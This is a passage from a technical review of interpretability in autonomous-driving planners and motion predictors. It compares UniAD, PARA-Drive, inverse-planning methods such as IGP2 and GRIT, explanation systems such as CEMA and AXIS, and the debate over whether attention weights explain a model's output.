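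The cyclist test suggests that such a layer could still work well for finding faults in recorded drives. Engineers could search for cases where perception has detected a cyclist but the cyclist concept stays near zero, including the many where the car behaved perfectly. Some of these would be the classifier's mistakes. In others, the cyclist would be missing from the network's input, and engineers could discover this without waiting for the emergency brake to fail.

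## End-to-end networks that also display their predictions

CW-Net forces a planner's decision through a layer of named numbers. Many end-to-end driving networks seem to offer a similar view of their decisions, because besides the car's own path they output boxes around other road users, forecasts of their movements and a map of the lanes. A screen can show these next to the plan, and viewers will tend to read them as an explanation, for example that the car slowed down because it expected a cyclist to swing out. That explanation is correct only if the forecast influenced the plan. Two research networks, UniAD (2023) and PARA-Drive (2024), display much the same things but connect them to the plan in very different ways.

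### How UniAD gets from cameras to a plan

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which keeps the stages of a modular stack but trains them together. UniAD converts images from cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view grid, where each cell holds a vector describing one patch of ground. Five modules then use the grid.

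1. Tracking uses queries (learned vectors, like those in Wayformer's decoder) to find road users and follow them over time. One extra query represents the automated car itself.
2. Mapping uses queries to find lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. Motion forecasting mixes information between the road users' queries and the map queries, then predicts several paths for each road user. The car's own query also passes through this module.
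4. Occupancy prediction estimates which cells of the grid road users will fill at each future moment.
5. Planning combines the car's query with a command such as "turn left" and with the grid, and outputs the car's path for the next 3 seconds.

The modules mostly pass vectors to each other. Separate output layers turn these vectors into boxes and paths that a person can read, but the planner doesn't take the displayed paths as input. Hu and colleagues preferred vectors to boxes because vectors carry more context, which reduces the effect of earlier mistakes.

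The occupancy map is an exception. Once the planner has produced a path $\hat\tau$, a correction step looks for a nearby path that stays away from the cells that the network expects to be full:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\;\lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t)$$

Here $\hat O^t$ is the predicted occupancy map at time $t$, and the penalty $D$ grows as the path approaches an occupied cell. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between keeping the original path and avoiding occupied cells. If the screen shows the path bending around an occupied cell, that cell may well have caused the bend.

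The correction's formula doesn't account for the edge of the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the correction lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which plans hit a kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### What UniAD's ablations measured

Hu and colleagues ran an ablation on UniAD, removing parts of the system to find out what they contributed. They trained versions with different combinations of tasks and compared the plans with recorded human driving from the nuScenes dataset.

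| Tasks trained alongside planning | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All four, as separate branches from the grid | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting, in a chain | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All four, in a chain | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The first three tasks reduced the error by 12 centimetres. Adding occupancy prediction barely changed the error but cut collisions by 40%. The correction step probably accounts for part of that cut, since in another comparison it reduced the collision rate at the 3-second mark from 1.39% to 1.05%.

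These results support training the tasks together, but they don't show that the finished network plans from its forecasts. Leaving a task out of training also changes the grid and the network's other vectors, so the planner may have improved only because training on forecasting produced a better grid. A more direct test would be to keep the trained weights, alter the cyclist's forecast or query, and check whether the plan changes.

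One of Hu and colleagues' own examples suggests that the display can fail to show what the plan is based on. In some scenes, the tracking module failed to detect objects or got their headings badly wrong, but the planned path was still reasonable. They present this as a strength, because later modules can recover from earlier errors. But if the plan accounted for an object the tracking module missed, it used information that never appeared on the display.

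### PARA-Drive: modules that engineers can switch off

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, removed UniAD's internal connections to find out which ones planning needed. Their error figures are lower than those above partly because they corrected several faults in the usual evaluation. (One was a grid so coarse that even the recorded human drivers appeared to hit things.)

| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
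|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.83 m | 0.40% |
| Without the map-to-forecasting link and the occupancy correction | 0.53 m | 0.13% |
| Also without the forecasting-to-planning link | 0.57 m | 0.20% |
| Also without the grid-to-planning link | 4.66 m | 5.88% |

Removing the first two connections improved the plans. Cutting the link from forecasting to planning as well increased the planning error by only 4 centimetres, though the collision rate rose. The plans became much worse only when the grid was also removed, leaving the planner with just the driving command.

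PARA-Drive therefore has no links between the modules. Mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning each draw on the grid separately, and training adjusts all four together. After training, an engineer can switch off the first three without changing the planned path, because the planner takes no input from them. With them off, the network still has to build the grid from the camera images, but it runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues suggest running the other modules "only when needed for interpretability, conducting safety checks, or user display".

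Leaving the same tasks out of *training* has a large effect.

| Task left out of training | Average error | Collision rate | Plans leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% |
| Mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% |
| Occupancy prediction | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% |
| Motion forecasting | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% |

So learning to forecast other road users improves the grid, which in turn improves the plan, even though the planner receives no forecasts. This fits the suspicion about UniAD's ablations. But parallel training doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues' version with separate branches did slightly worse than planning alone.

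Companies have a reason to switch off the modules that run before planning, because they take up computing time. In *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), UniAD took 465 milliseconds per cycle, and the four modules before planning accounted for 71.8% of that. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels more than 4 metres during one cycle. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites PARA-Drive's results as grounds for removing some modules. Newer planners may have no such modules to switch off. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that trains without any perception labels and scores 94.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a newer planning benchmark.

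### A forecast beside the plan

Suppose a car running PARA-Drive is following the cyclist towards the parked van. The screen shows a 70% chance that the cyclist will swing out, and the car stays back. It would have stayed back even with the motion module off, because the 70% played no part in its plan. The forecast and the plan will often agree because both are computed from the grid.

The displayed forecast shows that the grid contained enough information to predict the cyclist's movement. But the motion module, like Taş and Wagner's linear probes, can extract information that the planner doesn't use.

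This also limits control. In a modular stack, an engineer who raises the probability of swinging out from 2% to 70% makes the planner more likely to hold back. In PARA-Drive, the same edit changes only the displayed forecast. Retraining the motion module while keeping the grid fixed would improve the forecast, but the car would still overtake dangerously. Retraining the whole network might change the plan, but the engineer couldn't tell from an improved forecast whether it had.

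A company could make the displayed forecast affect the car's driving by adding a check that rejects any plan that crosses a forecast path. The check would catch cases where the grid contains the cyclist but the planner fails to respond. It would help much less when the grid has missed the cyclist, because the forecast and the plan would then probably both be wrong.

### How well a car can score with its own motion

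Claims about what a driving network uses are often based on its benchmark scores, but for several years those scores were little evidence of whether it used its cameras. Li and colleagues trained a small network called Ego-MLP that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, turning rate and driving command, with no images. They compared it with UniAD and with VAD, a similar network that represents the map as lines.

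| Model | Average error | Collision rate | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's motion given to the planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's motion given to the planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

(Li and colleagues average the error over all moments up to each time horizon, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

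With blank images, VAD's detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, so its display of other road users was useless. But its planning error rose by only 9 centimetres. When the researchers kept the original images and halved the speed given to the planner, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

This is mostly because of the data. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and when it is, its current motion is a good guide to its next 3 seconds. The recorded motion also comes from a human driver who could see the road. If the driver has already begun to brake for a cyclist, a network can plan to brake without detecting the cyclist. Designers now try to guard against this, as Gagvani and colleagues did with SMTS.

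In the blank-image test, VAD's collisions and kerb hits both rose by at least half, which suggests that it made some use of its cameras. Weng and colleagues also compared PARA-Drive, without the car's motion as input, with AD-MLP, an earlier network that uses only the car's motion and past path. Both had an average error of 0.56 metres over the whole validation set, but in the 686 harder frames, where the command was something other than going straight, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94% and PARA-Drive's was 0.14%.

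For UniAD, though, the shortcut considerably weakens the argument from ablations. The released version feeds the car's motion into the stage that builds the grid. Removing that input raised the error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres, while removing all four perception and prediction tasks from Hu and colleagues' version raised it by 0.13 metres. The two errors are measured differently, so the increases aren't exactly comparable, but the car's own motion evidently mattered a lot. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that a low open-loop error is little evidence of whether a planner reasons over the scene.

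Newer benchmarks have made this shortcut less useful, but other shortcuts remain. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. The planner then had information about a crossing ahead but not about whether anyone was on it.

| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| The car's own motion only | 72.9 |
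| Own motion and memories of the place | 91.1 |
| Own motion and current camera images | 93.7 |

The version with memories beat UniAD's published score of 83.4 without observing any current traffic, partly by driving cautiously where traffic was likely. It fell much further behind on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. GGDriver's 94.2 is also less impressive next to a score of 91.1 from memory, though GGDriver has a closed-loop driving score of 72.18 on Bench2Drive as well.

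### Replacing UniAD's planner

A planner that receives only the displayed outputs must base its plan on them. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) froze the trained UniAD network and replaced its planner with sixteen textbook planners, whose rules a person can read. They received UniAD's detected road users, its 6-second forecasts, its occupancy and road maps, the command and the car's own motion. They drove in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images and inserts other cars into recorded scenes.

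Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, which scored 32.0 out of 100. The best one scored 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's movement along that path, checking the movement at each moment against the forecast positions of moving cars.

In one scenario, a car stands still 20 metres ahead. The learned planner drives into it after 4 seconds, while the textbook planner treats the detected car as an obstacle and passes it on the left. Across the 80 scenarios with a standing car, the learned planner hit it 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. The textbook planner's advantage was largest in scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds, so greater caution doesn't fully explain it.

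The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs altogether. In 31 of those scenarios, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception network, and Look concludes that these crashes were the learned planner's fault. That seems right for most of them, but two cars on different paths soon receive different images, so the perception network may have performed better in one run than in the other. In another 131 scenarios both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't separate bad perception from bad planning.

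Depending on the forecast also makes a planner vulnerable to forecast errors. When another car steered deliberately at the automated one, UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn, and the textbook planner scored 12.9, no better than the learned planner's 13.9. Look tested only one end-to-end network, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that tends to steer around obstacles.

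### What a readable interface leaves out

The steering cars are a small example of the main argument for joint training, which is that a hand-designed interface passes on errors and discards information. If the cyclist glances over one shoulder before swinging out, but perception passes on only a box with a position and a speed, no later module can recover the glance. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) adds that boxes often lose the detector's uncertainty, so the planner cannot distinguish an uncertain detection of a cyclist from a confident one.

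Separate training also gives the modules different objectives. For a detector trained for average accuracy, a better box around a car parked across the road counts as much as a better box around the cyclist. In joint training, the planning error can flow back through the network and train the detector to be more accurate on whatever the plan depends on. In *DriveTransformer*, Jia, You and colleagues (2025) argue that the fixed order of perception, prediction and planning causes errors to accumulate and makes training unstable, even within one network.

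Weng and colleagues measured how much a readable interface worsens planning. They removed the planner's access to the grid and gave it information from the motion module either as boxes or as the module's queries, which people cannot read. The average error was 1.10 metres with boxes and 0.54 metres with queries, and the collision rates were 0.97% and 0.14%. This is strong evidence that the boxes left out useful information, at least for a learned planner in an open-loop test.

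How much that matters on the road is less clear, because Look's best planner worked from readable outputs and drove better than a learned planner with access to the vectors. Giving a planner more information can also make it drive worse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that compressing the scene information before it reached the planner made closed-loop driving substantially more robust. A narrow interface may therefore help driving even when it isn't readable, and a company could choose one that is both narrow and readable if the performance loss were small enough.

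### What the companies say they build

Waymo describes its system as a mixture of modular and end-to-end design. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components exchange learned vectors, and training signals flow through the whole model. The model also produces readable representations of objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo says these make it possible to validate the car's decisions while it drives, run simulations efficiently and evaluate the results. A separate onboard layer checks the paths that the main model generates. Abdel Madjid and colleagues had described Waymo's system as modular, with components that engineers test independently, but Waymo now claims advantages over both purely modular and purely end-to-end designs.

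Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against both using many small specialised models, which become "modular spaghetti" that is impossible to maintain at scale, and using a pure end-to-end network, whose decision-making is hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end networks and found them not safe enough for a service of its size.

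Waymo has published no experiment that would let outsiders check this, and it has an interest in the conclusion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the 2025 account as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

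Tesla, by contrast, moved away from modular design. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company used to prefer an explicit, modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug" but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He thus accepts that modular designs are easier to debug, the main advantage their defenders claim, but considers that advantage too small. Wayve, a British developer, trains a single foundation model for the whole driving task and argues that this adapts more easily to new cities. Axios lists both companies, along with Waabi, as building networks that go directly from sensor data to steering commands. The reasons Tesla and Wayve give don't address whether a person can read the link between prediction and planning.

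Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues cited its 2022 presentation as an example of one shared feature extractor with a separate branch for each task, the layout that PARA-Drive later extended to planning. Their classification comes from outside the company and covers an older product, and it doesn't show whether Mobileye's planner receives the branches' outputs.

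Even Waymo's description doesn't make clear what role its forecasts play. A component called the World Decoder predicts other road users' behaviour and also generates the car's path, but the company doesn't say whether the path depends on those predictions or only comes from the same vectors. If a forecast helps the validation layer reject a path, it affects the driving. But according to the 2025 account, the same decoder also supplies signals for that validation, so the check may not be fully independent of the plan. Waymo could settle much of this by publishing how often the layer rejects a path and how often it detects a road user that the main model has missed.

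## Predictors built from readable parts: inverse planning, decision trees and social-force rules

Engineers may not be able to tell how a network arrived at its forecasts. Some researchers avoid this problem by building the predictor from steps a person can follow. Much of this work comes from the University of Edinburgh and Five AI, a British self-driving company.

### Inverse planning

In *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) describe IGP2, a system that forecasts where a car will go by inferring its driver's goal. They assume that every driver is heading for one of a known list of goals, such as the exits of a junction, and uses manoeuvres from a fixed library: following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping.

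For each possible goal, IGP2 computes two plans. The ideal plan is the best route to the goal from where the car first appeared. The actual plan starts with what the car has really done so far and continues from there in the best way. "Best" means having the highest reward, a weighted sum of terms for travel time, jerky movement, sharp curves and distance to the car in front. The likelihood of the observed motion depends on the difference between the two rewards:

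$$L(\text{motion}\mid\text{goal})=\exp\bigl(\beta\,(r_{\text{actual}}-r_{\text{ideal}})\bigr)$$

If the car's motion suits the goal, the rewards are nearly equal and the likelihood is close to 1. Pointless braking or a detour lowers it. The number $\beta$, which Albrecht and colleagues set to 1, controls how harshly the formula treats imperfect driving. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the car move:

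$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{motion})=\frac{L(\text{motion}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g}L(\text{motion}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

Suppose a car brakes well before a junction where it can go straight or turn right. The two goals have equal prior probabilities, and the costs (negative rewards) below are invented.

| Goal | Cost of ideal plan | Cost of actual plan | Extra cost | Likelihood | Probability |
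|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 8.0 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Turn right | 11.0 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 91% |

The car is probably turning right, because a driver going straight on would not need to brake here, while a driver turning right has to slow down anyway. This explanation is easy to follow, and it is faithful because IGP2 computed the 91% from these costs alone.

Engineers can also change the forecast in predictable ways. If 90% of cars at this junction go straight on, engineers can set the prior to match, and the probability of a right turn falls to 53%. With equal priors and $\beta$ halved, it would be 76%.

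A faithful explanation of the forecast can still be wrong about the driver. If the driver braked for a pedestrian, for example, IGP2 would still count the braking as evidence of a turn, because it models only vehicles and neither plan takes the pedestrian into account. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), from the Edinburgh group, describes a successor called GOFI, which addresses a related problem by inferring hidden objects as well as goals. If a car stops for no visible reason, its driver may be able to see something that the automated car can't.

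### Planning with the probabilities

IGP2's planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of manoeuvres and records how well each one turns out. At the start of each simulation, it draws a goal and a path for every other vehicle according to their probabilities. The car in the example would turn right in about 91% of simulations and go straight on in the rest. The planner runs 30 simulations, chooses the manoeuvre with the best results, and repeats the process every second.

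Changing the forecast therefore changes the plan, which isn't true of PARA-Drive. But with only 30 simulations per planning round, a dangerous action that a driver has a 2% chance of taking will be missing from more than half of the rounds.

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated scenes, with 100 variations of each. In one, the automated car is waiting to join a road when an approaching car slows down and stops. Stopping makes sense only if that driver wants to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle. IGP2 infers that the driver will wait for the oncoming vehicle to pass, so the automated car uses the gap to pull out.

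The table gives average driving times in seconds. Of the other two planners, one assumed that vehicles would keep a constant speed, and the other always gave way to traffic with priority.

| Scene | IGP2 | Constant speed | Always giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane behind a slowing car | 5.97 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Joining a road at a junction | 7.24 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
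| Merging in front of a stopping car | 10.83 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

A version that planned only for each vehicle's most likely goal was slightly faster in the last two scenes. The researchers then made the other driver in those scenes behave irrationally, slowing down and then suddenly accelerating straight ahead. The single-goal version collided in 2–3% of runs and the full version in none, so keeping the less likely goals in the simulations evidently made the driving safer.

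The tests favoured IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose their manoeuvres from the same library that IGP2 uses to interpret them, which made one of its two assumptions true by design. IGP2 also received estimates of each vehicle's current manoeuvre from a simulated detector that always gave the correct one 90% probability.

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) later combined tree search with inverse reinforcement learning in *TreeIRL*, which drove more than 500 miles on real roads in and around Las Vegas.

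### Decision trees that a solver can check

Computing two plans per goal is slow. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) keeps the goal list and Bayes' rule but replaces the plans with decision trees learned from recorded traffic. Each tree applies at most seven tests to features such as the car's lane, speed and angle, and the distance to an oncoming vehicle. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each result multiplies it by a learned weight.

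At a T-junction in Germany, for example, one car is in the correct lane for going straight on, which multiplies the likelihood of that goal by 1.97. But it is already pointing more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left, away from the lane, which multiplies the likelihood by 0.30. The resulting likelihood is about 0.29. An engineer can read both reasons directly from the tree.

Brewitt and colleagues also translated the trees into logical formulas and gave them to Z3, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. A proof covers every possible input, not just the recorded ones used in an ordinary test. Checking a statement took about 65 milliseconds per tree.

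| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| At the T-junction, a car in the left-turn lane is most likely to turn left | Proved |
| At the T-junction, a car in the straight-on lane is most likely to go straight on | Counterexample |
| The same car has more than a 20% chance of going straight on | Proved |
| Being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely | Proved for 43 of 47 trees |
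| If a car has stopped with no stopped car in front, an oncoming vehicle never makes a goal across that vehicle's lane less likely | Proved for 44 of 47 trees |

In the T-junction counterexample, a car in the straight-on lane is stationary but still decelerating, and points 1.8 degrees to the left. The trees give it an 80% chance of turning left. Brewitt and colleagues consider this reasonable and conclude that their original expectation was wrong. But a car can be stationary and decelerating only at the instant it stops, so the solver needs constraints that specify which combinations of inputs are realistic. A stationary vehicle 33 metres ahead also gives the driver a reason to slow down other than turning left.

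The researchers also judged the forecasts in the four failed lane cases to be reasonable. They may be right, but a statement is a weak safety requirement if they drop it when it fails. The proofs cover only the trees, so a tree can satisfy every statement in the table and still misjudge what a driver will do.

Brewitt and colleagues also tested two neural networks on the same recordings. An LSTM, a small network that processes a track one step at a time, had the highest accuracy overall and was faster than GRIT. GRIT was about as accurate as the LSTM at two of the four sites and slightly less accurate at the other two. The researchers suggest that the LSTM may extract information from the raw track that GRIT's features leave out. A newer network might have beaten GRIT by a wider margin. The other network, GR-ESP, generates sample paths and counts how many end nearest to each goal. It was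 much less accurate than the other methods until the car had almost reached its goal.

IGP2 was also less accurate than GRIT and the LSTM. In 1.0% to 10.1% of cases, depending on the site, it found no plan for reaching the driver's actual goal and gave that goal a probability of zero. Running more simulations would not then prepare the automated car for what the driver was about to do.

### Explaining a decision with alternative histories

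IGP2's comparison of plans explains its forecasts, but passengers are more likely to ask about the car's own decisions, such as why it changed lanes. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built CEMA to answer such questions about IGP2.

To explain an automated car's lane change, CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before the decision and simulates 100 ways it could have continued. Other drivers pursue different goals in different simulations, and the car responds to them. CEMA then compares the simulations in which the car changed lanes with those in which it didn't. The difference in average reward shows the purpose of the lane change, such as saving time. To find the cause, CEMA fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did. A grammar program turns the highest-ranked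 results into sentences.

In one simulated conversation, CEMA's output explains that changing lanes will shorten the journey because the vehicle in front will be slower, since it is going to brake and turn right. The output doesn't explain why IGP2 predicted the right turn. A developer investigating a bad forecast would also want to know that, and would have to look at the costs of the plans to find out.

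Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the four scenes from Albrecht and colleagues' IGP2 paper, and the causes it found matched that paper's explanations, even with up to 20 vehicles in a scene. The match is only modest evidence of accuracy, since the two papers share authors. CEMA also ranks causes by correlation, which is a weakness. Braking, being slower and turning right often occur in the same simulations, so they share the credit even if only one of them made the car change lanes.

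In the user study, 54 people first explained the four scenes in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's scored 0.16 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who weren't told which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points and statistically significant. Trust in automated vehicles was 0.11 points higher among people who answered the trust questions after reading the explanations.

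These results show that people like the explanations, but higher trust is good only if the car is trustworthy. A better study would include scenes in which IGP2 makes a mistake and test whether the explanations help people notice. Several participants objected that the car took risks to save time. An explanation can help with such disagreements because it shows what the car was optimising for.

A successor, AXIS, replaces the fixed procedure with a language model that queries the simulator, for example about what would happen without a certain vehicle. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios, some with irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Its explanations scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher for correctness on a five-point scale than those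 from the same models without a simulator.

Another language model scored the explanations, and the comparison gave AXIS an advantage. AXIS writes a new explanation after each of up to ten rounds of queries, and the researchers reported the one that the scoring model rated best. The models without a simulator had a single attempt, so some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several tries.

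### A social-force rule inside a neural predictor

Another approach keeps the neural network and adds hand-written rules where engineers most want to understand or limit it. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) gave HPTR, one of the transformers that Taş and Wagner steered, a rule about which neighbours matter and a layer that keeps forecasts physically possible.

The rule builds on the social force model, a 1995 model of pedestrians in which people repel each other as if by physical forces. In TPK's version, every road user has an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in the direction of travel. A neighbour is important if it is inside the target's space, or if the target is about to move further into the neighbour's space. A car approaching quickly from behind therefore gets a high score, while a parked car that the target has already passed gets a low one. The neighbours'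 scores add up to 1.

HPTR's attention layers also compute weights that add up to 1. Baden and colleagues inserted a new attention layer at the end of the encoder and tried two ways of combining its learned weights $\alpha_j$ with the rule's scores $\beta_j$:

$$\alpha_j^{\text{mult}}=\frac{\alpha_j\beta_j}{\sum_k\alpha_k\beta_k}\qquad\alpha_j^{\text{gate}}=\sigma_j\alpha_j+(1-\sigma_j)\beta_j$$

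Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.7 to a car far behind and 0.3 to the car in front, while the rule gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two sets of weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.21 and 0.79. The gate $\sigma_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the network's weight to keep, with the rest coming from the rule. A gate of 0.4 for both cars gives 0.34 and 0.66. The final model uses the gate and adds a training penalty for deviating from the rule, because the network could otherwise learn to ignore it.

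Baden and colleagues say this brings the model's reasoning closer to human intuition, but they didn't test this with people. They show a scene in which HPTR gives a distant car behind the target a high weight and TPK does not. They also measured how far the attention weights were from the rule's scores in each scene, and whether larger differences went with larger forecast errors. The correlation was 0.13 for a network that had never used the rule and 0.23 for one that had. They suggest a monitoring system could use such differences to warn of bad forecasts.

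A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in error, very little for a warning system. In the finished model, the correlation was 0.12, no better than in the network without the rule. The correlation also may not be causal, since crowded scenes could both make forecasts harder and make attention weights less like the rule.

### The price of possible paths

The other addition has a clearer benefit. The network predicts accelerations and turning movements within fixed limits, rather than positions, and equations of motion turn them into a path. For example, no vehicle may accelerate or brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. By that standard, 88% of HPTR's forecasts contained an impossible movement, compared with none of TPK's.

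| Model | Passes through the training data | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR as published | 75 | 0.69 m | 1.28 m |
| HPTR retrained with TPK's loss function | 15 | 0.82 m | 1.49 m |
| With the social-force rule only | 15 | 0.82 m | 1.46 m |
| With the rule and the physical limits | 15 | 0.97 m | 1.67 m |
| The finished TPK model | 30 | 0.90 m | 1.51 m |

The rule had almost no effect on accuracy, but the physical limits raised the average error by 0.15 metres, or 18%, when the models had equal training. Baden and colleagues call the drop in accuracy slight, and comparing the finished model with the retrained HPTR gives a difference of 0.08 metres, but the finished model had twice as much training. The published HPTR is more accurate still, though it had a different loss function and much more training, so that difference doesn't measure the effect of the limits.

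Some of TPK's loss of accuracy comes from faults in the data. In Argoverse 2, 27% of the *recorded* paths break the same limits. One vehicle appears to accelerate at 202 metres per second squared, about 20 times gravity, which must be a tracking error. Even when fitted as closely as possible to the recorded paths, TPK's equations left an average error of 0.21 metres. Unlike a network, TPK can't improve its score by imitating such errors.

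In the terms used earlier, this is limiting. A cyclist can swing out around a van or stop behind it without breaking any physical law, so the limits don't help predict which the cyclist will do. The limits are also loose, allowing a pedestrian to move at up to 10 metres per second, which is a sprint.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

The claim that TPK is interpretable depends on reading attention weights as measures of importance. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) also reads them this way. In a scene where a car waits for pedestrians, it takes a high weight on the slowest pedestrian as a sign that the model considered that person.

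Researchers who study language have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the idea on text classifiers in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that they could often shuffle the weights at random with little effect on the output. They could also construct very different weights that gave practically the same prediction, which makes it hard to accept either set as *the* reason for it.

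Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the attention weights can't be judged separately from the rest of the model, which learned to work with them. They tested artificial weights like Jain and Wallace's in a simpler model, where these performed poorly, so the original weights did contain something useful. But they also found tasks where a model did about as well with equal weights for every word, so the weights can't explain much in those tasks.

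Deletion tests give mixed results. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found that the words with the highest weights usually mattered more to the model's decision than those with the lowest, but they often had to remove many words before the decision changed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has a decisive theoretical argument.

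*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports an experiment closer to what TPK does, in which a model's attention was trained to match human judgement. People then found its attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time, up from 87.9%, but the weights were worse than a random ranking at identifying which word had most influenced the output. The training had made the explanation more plausible without making it faithful, and TPK's training penalty could easily have the same effect.

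Even a faithful attention weight may not help the person reading it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. In their experiments with people, attention-based explanations still didn't help users decide how far to trust and rely on a model.

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, represented traffic as a graph in which attention-weighted links connect lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. This did not reduce accuracy on nuScenes, where the average error over five paths was 1.27 metres, compared with 1.28 for the model they built on.

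They then compared the weights with GNNExplainer, a post hoc method that searches for the smallest part of the graph that preserves the forecast. Removing the links that attention ranked as important changed the forecast in 57% of cases, compared with 47% for GNNExplainer, though attention had marked more links. When they instead *kept* only the important links, the forecast changed in 96% of cases for attention and 97% for GNNExplainer. Neither method, then, had found everything the forecast depended on. (These scores count how often a forecast changed and do not show by how much.)

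Another problem with TPK is that the rule controls only the last attention layer in the encoder. Earlier layers have already mixed information between road users, so the vector for the car in front may also contain information about the car behind. A low weight on the car behind therefore doesn't show that the forecast ignores it. Baden and colleagues could test this much as the Shapley studies did, by deleting the neighbours with the highest and lowest weights and comparing the effects.

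### Imperfect drivers and missing goals

The calculation that produces a prediction in IGP2 or GRIT is also its explanation, so neither method depends on reading attention weights. Their main weakness is in what their designers specified beforehand.

IGP2's likelihoods depend on people driving almost optimally, an assumption that *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) identifies in inverse planning generally. The formula tolerates random imperfections but not systematic ones. If most drivers in a town brake much earlier than necessary, IGP2 will keep predicting that they will turn.

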